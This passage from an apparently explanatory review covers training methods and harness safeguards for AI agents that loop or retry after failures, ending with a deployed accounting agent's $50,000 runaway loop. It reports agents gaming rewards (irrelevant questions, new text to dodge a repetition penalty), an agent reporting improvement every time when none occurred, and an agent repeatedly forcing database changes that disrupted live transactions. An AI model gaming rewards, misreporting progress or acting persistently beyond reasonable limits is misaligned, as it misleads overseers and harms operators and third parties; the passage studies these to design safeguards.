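Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, leaves the outcome reward unchanged and moves credit between the steps of a run. Reinforcement learning of this type gives each step $t$ an advantage, $A_t$, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that step. AREW labels a step $+1$ if it was informative, $-1$ if it was not, and $0$ if this is unclear. It then replaces the advantage with

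$$\hat{A}_t = A_t + \lambda u_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{cases} 1/n_+ & \text{if the label is } +1,\\ -1/n_- & \text{if the label is } -1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of steps with each label and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Say an agent reruns a failing build twice, reads the log, and then makes a faulty repair. If the reruns are labelled uninformative, reading the log is labelled informative, and the repair gets no label, the values of $u_t$ are $-\tfrac12$, $-\tfrac12$, $1$ and $0$. Training now favours reading the log even though the run failed. Asking more questions does not earn a run more in total, because the corrections add up to zero. But AREW changes nothing in a run with no informative step, so the agent must sometimes find a useful check by itself.

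The labels are easy to produce. A question counts as informative if the user's reply contains something new. AREW can also label belief updates by checking whether the agent's stated confidence in the correct answer rose. This requires knowing that answer during training. The table shows scores on three of the tasks for the version that labels both questions and belief updates.

| Task and model | Untrained | Outcome-only | AREW |
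|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3 | 11.0 | 77.7 |
| MediQ, Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
| MediQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | 63.5 | 70.8 |
| Hard troubleshooting, Qwen2.5 7B | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 |
| Hard troubleshooting, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 31.0 | 49.0 |

Across seven tasks, two models and two versions of the method, AREW beat outcome-only training in all 28 comparisons, once by only 0.4 points. It also improved measures of how much the agents asked and how well they used the answers. The 50.5 for Qwen on MediQ differs from the 61.00 in the "Unknown" test, probably because the settings differed.

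The other two of the nine tasks come from the telecom part of τ²-bench. In one, a 7-billion-parameter agent worked alone, and AREW raised its reward and sharply reduced its tool errors without making runs longer. In the other, a 14-billion-parameter agent worked with a simulated customer who could also carry out repairs. With outcome-only training, the agent increasingly talked the customer through repairs and used its own tools less, so problems that needed those tools stayed hard. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.20 with outcome-only training and 0.50 with AREW. In at least the solo task, a step earned a positive label when it matched an action the benchmark expected, which rewards progress towards a known solution more than it rewards information-seeking.

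In theory, AREW's labels need to be right only slightly more than half the time, after weighting steps by importance. Zou and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels at random. With half flipped, the score on hard troubleshooting fell from 36.0 to 23.3, close to the 21.3 from outcome-only training. The score on the preference task fell from 80.3 to 30.3, still well above the 18.3 from outcome-only training, even though labels flipped half the time contain no information. The preference score was also higher with 20% of labels flipped (65.0) than with 10% (40.0). Gaps of ten points or more may therefore be partly chance.

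An agent could exploit AREW by asking for facts that are new but irrelevant. A crude label would also penalize a sensible retry, because it does not account for how likely the retry was to work. The main results come from new problems of the kinds each agent had trained on, so they do not show whether agents would also learn to ask for information in other kinds of tasks.

### Penalising repeated observations

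A simpler approach is to make repetition expensive. Dupty and colleagues turn their check for repeated observations, described earlier, into a penalty during training:

1. Keep a list of all the observations in the run so far.
2. After each action, look for an exact copy of the new observation in the list.
3. If there is one, subtract a penalty $\gamma$ from the reward for that step.
4. If there isn't, leave the reward alone and add the observation to the list.

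The agent gets no bonus for finding something new, so it cannot gain reward by exploring aimlessly. The total penalty is $\gamma$ times the number of repeated observations. Dupty and colleagues set $\gamma$ to one fortieth of the reward for completing the task.

They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld, the simulated household, one with the penalty and one without, keeping all other settings the same. After 100 training steps, they tested both on the same 128 tasks in familiar rooms and another 128 in rooms neither had seen.

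| Measure | Familiar rooms, no penalty | Familiar rooms, penalty | New rooms, no penalty | New rooms, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Searching actions that revealed something new | 43.5% | 67.4% | 40.4% | 67.1% |
| Runs in which the agent found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions followed by a valid one | 47.2% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 64.2% |

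The agent with the penalty repeated itself less, looked in more places and completed more tasks. Only the penalty differed, so this is good evidence that it caused the change, although the test compared only one trained agent of each type. After 300 training steps, an agent trained with the penalty completed 94.5% of tasks in new rooms. An agent trained with GiGPO, a method that gives finer credit to individual steps but has no penalty for repetition, completed 82.8%.

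The penalty works especially well in ALFWorld because of how the simulator reports failure. Dupty and colleagues assume that every invalid action returns the same message and changes nothing. After the first invalid action in a run, the penalty therefore applies to every later one, including actions the agent has never tried. This teaches the agent to check that an action is possible as well as to avoid repeating itself. Ordinary software returns a different error for each kind of mistake, so the effect would be weaker there. In a simulated web shop, the agent trained with the penalty repeated an action or observation in 40.8% of steps, only slightly less than GiGPO's 43.3%.

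The method also treats an identical observation as worthless, which is wrong for transient faults. In the build example, a second "build failed" makes a transient cause much less likely, but the agent is penalized for seeing it. The penalty may do little harm when a retry could decide the whole task. The agent gains $40\gamma$ if the retry works and loses $\gamma$ if it returns the same error, so the penalty deters only retries with less than about a one in 41 chance of success. The problem is worse for polling, or checking repeatedly whether a long job has finished. Reading "still running" 30 more times after the first would cancel three quarters of the reward for success.

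An agent could avoid the penalty by taking useless actions that produce new text. This is difficult in ALFWorld because the simulator uses fixed phrases. It would be easy in a system that adds the current time to every error message, since no two messages would match. Dupty and colleagues caution that larger models may have less of the problem to begin with, and that their results come from text-based worlds with few possible actions.

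### Rewarding information directly

An agent that avoids repetition may still collect facts that do not help it. Some researchers therefore reward each step by how much it teaches the agent about the answer. Wang et al. (2026), in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, train search agents this way. After each turn, the method measures how probable the model finds the correct answer, $y^*$, and rewards the increase. In simplified notation,

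$$r_t = P(y^* \mid h_t) - P(y^* \mid h_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ is the record of the run after turn $t$. A misleading search result earns a negative reward if it makes the correct answer seem less likely. The increases add up to the total change in confidence, as *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* also notes for gains of this type, so an agent cannot collect more by spreading one discovery over several searches.

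This method, combined with a reward for the final answer, beat other training methods on benchmarks like those used in training and on different ones. *A²TGPO* (2026) refined the reward and, on seven question-answering benchmarks, outperformed the methods it was compared with, but it left longer agent tasks to future work. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished runs to continue, so more training effort goes into promising searches.

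All this requires a known correct answer during training. That suits factual questions better than repairs, because a broken program can have many good fixes. The reward also measures the model's confidence in the correct answer, not the evidence behind it. A useless search could still earn credit if the model's own reasoning afterward raises that confidence.

Kong and colleagues reward a different change that requires no answer key. Their method looks at the agent's next action, $a_{t+1}$, and compares how probable it was given the real observation, $o_t$, with how probable it would have been if the observation had read "No information found." Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

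$$r_t = \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, o_t) - \log \pi(a_{t+1} \mid h_t, \varnothing),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $h_t$ is now the record before the observation, and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder. This is closer to the value of information than a fall in uncertainty is. In the earlier example of two servers, looking at the status page earns almost nothing, because the agent will rerun the build either way. Reading the log earns something if it makes the agent switch from a rerun to a repair.

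But the changed action may be worse, and an agent that misreads the log can earn as much reward as one that reads it correctly. The reward also depends only on the agent's next action. In the database example, reading the first of the two version numbers would earn little, because the agent would read the other number next whatever the first one was.

Kong and colleagues found that the information reward works poorly on its own. The table gives average scores over three groups of tasks: conversations with simulated users, collaborative programming and τ²-bench.

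| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other reinforcement-learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Information and outcome rewards | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Training with the information reward alone did not improve the 4-billion-parameter model. The full method gives the information reward more weight when a group's outcomes are all alike than when they differ.

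This weighting also makes it harder to game the reward by asking vague questions that draw long answers. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were specific questions about something the task required, while 12.4% were general open questions. When the researchers removed the weighting, general questions became much more common and conversations grew longer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that each such addition gives the model something new to exploit.

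When agents were trained with the full method, their runs on the conversations and the programming tasks got longer early in training and then shorter, so they did not just keep asking more questions. On τ²-bench, where the untrained model's runs were already long, they got shorter from the start. In the conversations, the questions that earned reward moved into the first few turns as the agent learned to clarify before acting.

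Some of this carried over to new tasks. The agents trained on five kinds of simulated tasks and were then tested on three others. On one of these, which required identifying a hidden object, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.292 without training, 0.424 with the best other method and 0.488 with the information reward. On all three new tasks, other forms of reinforcement learning achieved at least two thirds of the improvement, so the information reward added at most a third.

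It is also unclear how much such rewards add when other conditions are equal. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training for information-seeking, cites a controlled comparison of search agents in which outcome-only rewards remained competitive with more elaborate ways of assigning credit. The range of documents the agents could search substantially affected the results.

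### Games in which exploring pays

Another option is to train a model on examples of good and bad questions. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) used the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden item by asking yes-or-no questions. Llama 2-Chat 7B, now a very old model, proposed questions about sets of eight items and predicted the answer for each item. A question was good if it split the eight items evenly, which gives an expected information gain of 1 bit, and bad if its expected gain was less than 0.8 bits. The researchers then trained the model on 55,000 pairs of questions to prefer the good one in each pair.

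On new items from familiar categories, it found the hidden item in 68.9% of games, up from 56.7%, and needed 5.2 questions instead of 7.1 when it succeeded. With celebrities, a category absent from training, it needed 5.1 questions instead of 7.6, but its success rate hardly changed. With sets of 29 unrelated items, its success rate rose from 17.2% to 31.0%, although its questions became slightly less informative on average (0.28 bits instead of 0.31). So either something other than more informative questions caused that last improvement, or the average doesn't reflect the change in the questions that did.

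Imitating good questions was not enough. The model's success rate fell to 46.6% when it was trained to imitate games that contained only good questions. The preference method also has weaknesses. It relies on the model's own predicted answers, so a question can look good because those predictions are wrong. It also ignores how much effort a question takes and treats every item as equally likely, although an agent looking for a fault usually has some idea which causes are more common.

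In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for succeeding in few turns and left it to discover which questions helped it do so. Their method, PAPRIKA, is closely related to meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. They used ten kinds of task, including 20 Questions, Battleship, Minesweeper, a murder mystery and customer service. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each training task at least 20 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over a randomly chosen worse one.

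Training then favors exploration only to the extent that it helps the agent finish sooner. Training on about 22,500 trajectories raised the model's average success rate by 47% in relative terms and reduced the number of turns it needed. Its scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions hardly changed.

Tajwar and colleagues tested transfer by training an agent on nine kinds of task and testing it on a tenth. In one such test, the agent has 20 tries to find out which of several buttons gives the highest reward. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25%, though the test set contained only one version of the game. On Mastermind, in which the player deduces a secret code, the improvement was minimal. The researchers do not expect the training to transfer to every task, and think it could worsen performance on some.

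The agents could also get credit for failed attempts, because a second language model played the environment in several of the games and sometimes recorded a failure as a success. Tajwar and colleagues used a separate judge to remove these attempts before training. PAPRIKA also depends on the starting model, because a model that never succeeds at a task produces no good attempts to learn from.

### Learning to weigh information against its price

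PAPRIKA counts every action as one turn, so an agent may learn to save turns without learning when to spend a minute reading a log before a 20-minute build and when to rerun a six-second test immediately. Giving actions different penalties in the reward may not teach this either. In the file-reading task, Ding and colleagues trained an agent with such penalties, but it still tested first regardless of their size.

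Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, train models on the decision itself. Their tasks have two options, to act or to hold back, and state the cost of each mistake. If acting unnecessarily costs $c_1$ and failing to act when needed costs $c_2$, the best choice is to act whenever

$$p \ge \frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2},$$

where $p$ is the probability that action is needed. For example, if unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000, a university should offer support when the risk of dropping out is at least 9.1%.

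Each model first estimated the probability with no costs in the prompt. It was then fine-tuned on examples that combined its own estimate with the best action for the stated costs. This training therefore teaches a model to act on its beliefs but does not make those beliefs more accurate. The experiment used six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters.

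Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Training reduced these errors in all six models. When three of the larger models also learned to write out the calculation, their error rate fell below 2% for costs presented in familiar ways. The skill transferred well to new subjects, such as from finance to medicine, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. Models trained to answer without reasoning still made errors in 16–43% of cases when tested on a type of presentation left out of training.

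Yamin and colleagues also trained the models to notice when a cost was missing. Since there was no reward to exploit, the main risk was that a model would learn a superficial cue, such as prompt length. The researchers guarded against this by replacing the missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Before training, models that answered without reasoning identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11–43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the rest in at least 93%. But they then made more mistakes on complete problems than models trained only to decide. Using two models together, one to spot missing costs and one to decide, produced correct responses in 88–99% of cases for five of the six models.

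Naming a missing cost is a step towards choosing a check, but the agent still has to judge whether the cost is worth finding out and then find it. The researchers leave both steps to future work. Search agents have come closer to doing this. Huang and colleagues describe CoBRA, a method that compares how an agent does on a question with and without a search tool, and trains it to search when the tool helps. The difference between the two results is roughly the value of the search, measured afterwards. Another method they review trained an agent to work within different search budgets, and the agent also did well on budgets not used in training.

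The table separates three things that training might achieve. The sizes are those of the models that the researchers trained.

| Achievement | Evidence | Model size, in parameters | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating less | Dupty and colleagues: fewer repeated observations and better recovery | 1.5 billion | To new rooms in the same simulation |
| Gathering more useful information | Zou and colleagues: more informative questions and better use of answers | 7–8 billion | To new problems of the same kind |
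| | Kong and colleagues: earlier and more specific questions | 4–7 billion | To three new kinds of task |
| | Tajwar and colleagues: more success in fewer turns | 8 billion | To most games left out of training, but hardly to Mastermind |
| Weighing information against its price | Yamin and colleagues: decisions that fit stated costs, without any gathering of information | 2–12 billion | To new subjects, less well to new presentations |

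Researchers have shown that training can make small models repeat themselves less and gather more information, but there is little evidence that it can teach them to weigh a check against its price. Huang and colleagues list this as an open problem because an agent has to predict the value of evidence it has not seen, while the prices and quality of sources change. Search strategies learned with one search engine can also work less well with another.

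Larger models may respond differently to all of these methods. A strong model already reads most logs correctly, so it is less likely to start out in the self-locking trap, and it succeeds often enough to learn from its own good examples. But if the reward depends only on the outcome and ignores time and money, training gives even a strong model no reason to prefer a quick, cheap check to a slow, expensive one.

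Huang and colleagues suggest training agents under varied penalties and testing the decisions they make before they see any evidence. For failed builds, developers could vary the rerun time between a few seconds and an hour, include both transient and persistent faults, and subtract every minute spent from the reward. With the probabilities used earlier and a log that takes one minute to read, an agent that had learned to weigh the two options would retry first when a rerun took less than 48 seconds and read the log first when it took longer. An agent that had only learned to avoid repetition would read the log first in both cases.

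## Limits and checks built into the software around the model

A developer can change how an agent handles failures without retraining the model, because the harness runs every action and controls what the model sees next. It can automatically retry some failed calls, block others, end the run, or require the agent to investigate before continuing.

### Sorting errors before the model sees them

The simplest measure is to have the harness apply the status code rules described earlier, retrying errors that are probably transient and passing the rest to the model. Sample code from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, retries a few times if the status code is on a short list and stops otherwise.

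Some models retry too rarely. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated a call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. A harness that retries timeouts automatically avoids this problem. But it can classify an error only if the message contains some clue to the cause, which a message like "build failed" does not.

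The harness should also wait between retries. Under exponential backoff, the wait grows by a fixed factor after each failure, usually up to a maximum. Amazon adds a random element, called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all return together. In a common version, the wait before retry $n$ is a random time between zero and

$$\min(m,\; b\,2^{\,n-1}),$$

where $b$ is the first limit and $m$ is the maximum. With $b$ at 1 second and $m$ at 20 seconds, the limits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 20 seconds. Waiting also makes each retry better evidence about the cause, since two attempts a second apart would probably fall within the same outage.

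### How retries keep a failing service down

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its guide to running large services, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and their senders try again a second later. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200. The number of retries keeps growing and may crash the server. Even if new requests then fall to 9,000 a second, the retries can keep it overloaded.

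Engineers call an outage that outlasts its original cause a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 21 in public incident reports, and retries sustained more than half. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and one lasted over three days. Such failures are rare, as Amazon engineers note in *Analyzing metastable failures* (2025), but they caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. These incidents involved ordinary software, but a service cannot distinguish an agent's retries from a conventional program's.

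Backoff does not always prevent this. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that backoff reduces a long overload only if it makes waiting clients send fewer requests in total. This happens with a small group of programs that each finish one request before starting the next. With a million people who each visit a website once a day, delaying retries only moves the work to later. By the same reasoning, backoff should help when a few agents work through their tasks one call at a time, but much less when a developer keeps starting thousands of independent agents.

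Engineers therefore also limit the total number of retries. Amazon's client software lets calls retry freely until they use up a shared allowance, and then only at a fixed rate. Google suggests limiting a whole process to, for example, 60 retries a minute. Retrying in only one layer also helps, because tries multiply across layers, as in Amazon's database example. An agent adds more layers. If the network library, the harness and the model each try three times, one intended action can produce 27 requests.

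A circuit breaker temporarily stops all requests to a failing service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. While closed, the breaker lets requests through and counts recent failures. If there are too many, it opens and rejects every request immediately. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few requests through. It closes if they succeed and reopens if one fails. Some breakers instead send the service a small test request at intervals, a diagnostic action the harness can take without calling the model.

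Amazon prefers the shared allowance because circuit breakers are difficult to test and can slow recovery. A breaker can also block requests that would have worked. In Microsoft's example, a database is split into parts, and failures in one part can lead the breaker to cut off access to the working parts. An agent that sends a series of malformed requests could cause the same problem if the breaker counts them as failures of the service.

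### Caps on steps and spending

A limit on automatic retries does not stop the model from requesting the same action again, so developers also cap whole runs. In *CodeClash* (2025), a competition between coding agents, each editing session was limited to 30 turns and $1. Agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

A cap's main drawback is that it also stops agents that would have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) tested a proposal to end a coding agent's run at the 75th percentile of its usual length. On recorded runs by Qwen3.6-27B, this saved 13–21% of the cost but reduced the share of tasks solved by 8–16 percentage points. If the harness instead submitted the agent's unfinished work at the cap, the loss was at most 4.3 points. Checking whether the program works is a better guide to when to stop than counting turns. Stopping once the work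 first passed a test saved 26–31% of the cost and lost no more than 3 points on the same runs, though it lost 3.9 points on a fresh set of tasks.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that coding agents solved 63.0% to 82.4% of tasks, depending on the token cap, and solved fewer under tighter caps. Telling an agent its budget helped no more than adding a sentence with no useful content. This fits the earlier finding that some models hardly respond to how many resources a check uses. A harness can enforce a budget, but the agent may not limit its actions to stay within it.

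### Detecting repeated calls and results

A duplicate-call guard compares each new tool call with recent ones. The harness described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each call's tool name and arguments to a short code and keeps the last 20 codes. It catches a loop within three repetitions and asks the user whether to allow the call. The harness's developers added the guard after agents kept trying to read a file that did not exist, which their step limits were too coarse to catch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter formula that counts a single repeat among recent calls as a loop, so it would flag even one sensible retry after a timeout.

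Few researchers have measured whether these guards help. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the harness reminded an agent to change its approach after five identical calls in a row and ended the run after eight identical failing ones. All the agents had this guard, so the study cannot show its effect. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent that runs genetics software, an open model often repeated a call instead of finishing. A message telling it to summarise its work stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases, but the paper did not compare these with real runs that lacked the message. Its controlled test used simulated models, one programmed to obey the message and one to ignore it, so it shows only that the harness code works.

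*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a second language model to catch repeated answers with trivial changes. If an agent submitted three or more answers in a row without running any code in between, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were equivalent, and the harness ended the run if they were. This check can catch reworded answers, but it can also misclassify a small, important correction as a repeat.

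Other detectors, like DeLoop's, check results. A harness can also treat an agent as stuck if the agent's environment has not changed for a set number of steps. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a separate program measured whether the agent's work had improved. If it had not, the program left a rejection note that the agent had to read before its next attempt. The agent reported an improvement every time, and evaluators that read only its transcript often accepted these reports. Agents checked by the separate program achieved more than agents that judged their own progress.

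Each method can miss a real loop or stop useful repetition.

| Measure | A loop it misses | Useful repetition it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on steps | Three pointless 20-minute builds in a short run | Checking a two-hour job once a minute |
| Cap on model spending | Cheap queries that keep starting expensive cloud jobs | A tenth independent attempt at a hard problem |
| Duplicate-call guard | Rerunning a failed build under a new name each time | Asking for a job's status with the same command |
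| Guard against repeated observations | A failing command whose error includes the current time | Reading "still running" until a job finishes |
| External measure of progress | Changes that raise the score without fixing the fault | Rerunning a test to learn how often it fails |

Developers can avoid the problem with slow jobs by giving the agent a tool that responds only when the job ends. Checking a two-hour job then takes one call instead of 120, so the guards can stay strict. It is harder to keep guards that measure progress from interfering with investigation, because reading a log never improves a program by itself.

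### Finding missing limits in an agent's code

A cap is useless if the developer leaves it out or puts it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, present IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such mistakes in source code without running it. An "infinite agentic loop", in their terms, is a cycle that can keep triggering model queries, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. IAL-Scan searches for these in four steps:

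1. It reads the Python code and extracts loops, model and tool calls, updates to stored messages, exits and limits. It recognises the conventions of eight agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents, because a framework can create a loop that the developer never wrote as one.
2. It joins these elements into a dependence graph. Each link shows how one element can lead to another, for example through a retry or when one agent hands a task to another.
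3. It finds groups of elements in which each can lead to every other, since a program can go round such a group repeatedly. It keeps the groups that an agent can reach and that either repeat costly steps or keep adding to the stored text.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count. Neither does a cap on an inner loop if an outer loop can keep restarting it.

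GPT-5.5 then filters out doubtful cases. One confirmed loop was in the harness of a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty reply, the harness added the message "Respond with a real output" and queried the model again, with no limit on the number of tries.

The researchers scanned 6,549 agent projects. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and the filter reduced these to 74. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six candidates had limits that IAL-Scan had not detected. Of the confirmed loops, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no cap on turns.

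The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more loops by reviewing what two simpler methods had flagged, and nobody reviewed all the code by hand. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same candidates. The researchers identified code that could loop without limit, but did not measure how often it does so in use.

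IAL-Scan excludes loops whose only fault is that the agent makes no progress, unless this can be seen in the code. It would not flag an agent that can rerun the same failing build 50 times under a cap of 50.

### Requiring a diagnosis before a new plan

A harness can also require an agent to investigate before it plans. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested this with InfoSeeker, a system that first prompts the model to choose actions that test its understanding of the situation. The harness runs these actions, and the model summarises what they revealed, then plans how to complete the task. If the plan fails, the cycle starts again.

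The InfoSeeker experiments used five kinds of simulated task, most of which had a version with a hidden fault. A robot arm's controller added a fixed error to every command, a mobile robot moved right when told to go left, and paint tubes had the wrong labels. In the block-stacking tasks, the model did not know at first whether it was already holding a block. The table compares InfoSeeker with the best of four other planning methods in these harder versions. Each figure is the share of tasks the agent completed within 100 steps.

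| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | Best other | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| Robot navigation | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| Mixing paint, dirty container | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
| Mixing paint, wrong labels | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| One stack of blocks | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Several stacks of blocks | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

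The paper's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was 10 points. With several stacks of blocks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best alternative on both models. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, it did about as well as the other methods.

Even when Fang and Ke added a warning that something might be wrong to the other methods' prompts for the single-stack task, the best of them had a success rate of only 28%, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. In a separate test on that task, adding only the investigation step to a plain planner raised its success rate from 42% to 82%. This is good evidence that investigating caused the improvement. But the researchers designed these tasks around hidden faults, which favours an agent that investigates. On an existing travel-planning benchmark, InfoSeeker completed 6.11% of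 tasks, compared with 5.56% for the best alternative.

Both models are now old, and a stronger one might test the robot arm without being told to. A 2026 paper on a different compulsory step suggests that the benefit could shrink with stronger models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* required agents to write a plan and keep it up to date. On real software bugs, this raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter model from 13.6% to 25.2%. The success rate of a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.8%. The larger model's cost also fell by about 30%, largely because the agent did less checking after its edits. This is only indirect evidence about InfoSeeker, because writing a plan is different from diagnosing a fault.

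### Clearer errors and cleaner contexts

A harness can also change how it presents an error. It can leave the error in the tool's output, repeat it in a separate note, or put it in a new user message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested software that made such changes automatically. The software improved recovery from explicit errors on one benchmark, ToolMaze, but had no measurable effect on another, Loud/Quiet.

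The harness can run quick checks automatically instead of leaving the decision to the model. In the harness-design study, the harness checked every edited Python file for mistakes such as syntax errors and added any it found to the result of the edit. The agent could then fix a typo without using a turn to run tests. Similarly, a developer could have the harness attach the last lines of the log to every "build failed" message.

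The study also tested clearing old material from the context by deleting old tool outputs, summarising them, or both. This raised the success rate on software bugs by an average of 35.7 percentage points when the context could hold 32,000 tokens, but by only 2.7 points when it could hold 128,000. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from ending when the context filled up, and the agents otherwise behaved much as before. These results give little reason to think that a cleaner context breaks loops, although cutting back the history did help the small models described earlier.

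Some versions of the harness let agents retrieve deleted outputs, but in more than half of the settings tested, no agent ever did. A harness that deletes a log should therefore keep the important lines in the agent's context, because the agent may not retrieve them.

### What a harness can guarantee

A harness can put a firm limit on the cost of model queries. If it allows at most $N$ queries, each reading at most $L$ tokens and writing at most $M$, the bill cannot exceed

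$$N\,(p_{\text{in}}L + p_{\text{out}}M),$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. The harness-design study allowed 300 steps, a context of 128,000 tokens and 16,384 tokens of output per step. At the prices it used for the 550-billion-parameter model, the most a run could cost was about $30. Runs on software bugs without any clearing of the context averaged $2.08. A limit that leaves room for unusually long runs will therefore allow a lot of waste in ordinary ones. It also covers only the model, so an agent could still start an expensive cloud job with a single cheap query.

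A harness can also force an agent to take a particular step before it repeats an action. For example, it can measure how long the last build took and, if the build was slow, refuse a rerun until the agent has opened the log. By the earlier calculations, this check is worth requiring for a 20-minute build but not for one that takes a few seconds. The developer has to estimate how likely each kind of fault is and decide in advance that the log is the right thing to check. The agent can still open the log, misread it and rerun the build.

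## Deployed agents: what persistence costs and whom it can harm

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour while trying to correct one faulty record. The company used the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. No attacker was involved. The agent came across a corrupted null (a marker for a missing value), and its formatting tool failed. It kept trying to force a correction, which ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

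The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for a security news site, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the incident in detail.

The totals average more than four calls a second and roughly $3.30 a call. A language model usually needs a few seconds to choose an action, so the agent probably did not choose each call separately. Churchill describes every attempt as another burst of paid calls. If each attempt set off 50 calls, 300 attempts would account for the whole bill.

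A corrupted value does not repair itself, so this was a persistent failure. Even an agent that first suspected a transient fault should soon have rejected that explanation. With the probabilities from the build example, ten failures in a row reduce the chance of a transient cause to about one in ten million, unless a single long outage made all the attempts fail.

Churchill argues that the harness should have checked a spending limit and a call limit before every paid call. At $3.30 a call, a limit of 200 calls would have held the bill to about $670. The company could also have restricted the agent to proposing corrections, which a person or another program would apply. The loop would still have wasted money, but it could not have disrupted live transactions.

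A spending alert can arrive too late. On Amazon's cloud, the activity log records a model call within minutes, but the charge appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). A company that watched only its bill would not learn about an agent's one-hour loop until the next day.

### What case reports can show

The accounting case shows that a loop can do real damage, but few details are public. Churchill's account is second-hand, omits the names of the company and the model, and includes no trajectory. It is unclear whether the agent repeated one command or tried thousands of variations, and whether it ever looked at the faulty record.

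Few other published cases clearly involve repetition. Many stories of runaway agents are about overspending, such as renting expensive machines for a job that needed cheap ones. Galileo Research (2026) summarises a two-week live test in which two agents got stuck in a conversation with each other. This is plausible, since Hou and colleagues found code that lets agents converse without limit. But the summary is anonymous, and a conversation can repeat itself without any action having failed.

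Larger collections of incidents have their own problems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, including some in which loops ran up charges. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The chart lists 10 cases of financial harm, but the text gives 19.

Even a careful count would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many runs the cases came from. 188 cases would be about one in 53,000 if agents had completed 10 million runs, or one in 5.3 million if they had completed a billion. The cases that reach the public are also unusual. A company will notice a $50,000 bill but may never notice an agent that wastes 50 cents a day on pointless reruns, and it may not disclose an embarrassing loss. I would not be surprised if the small losses added up to more than the large ones, but no published count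 can show whether they do.

### Costs that fall on other people

An agent that repeats a failed call also uses other people's systems. Four calls a second would hardly matter to a service that can handle 10,000, but 2,500 agents doing the same would use all its capacity, and their retries could then keep it overloaded.

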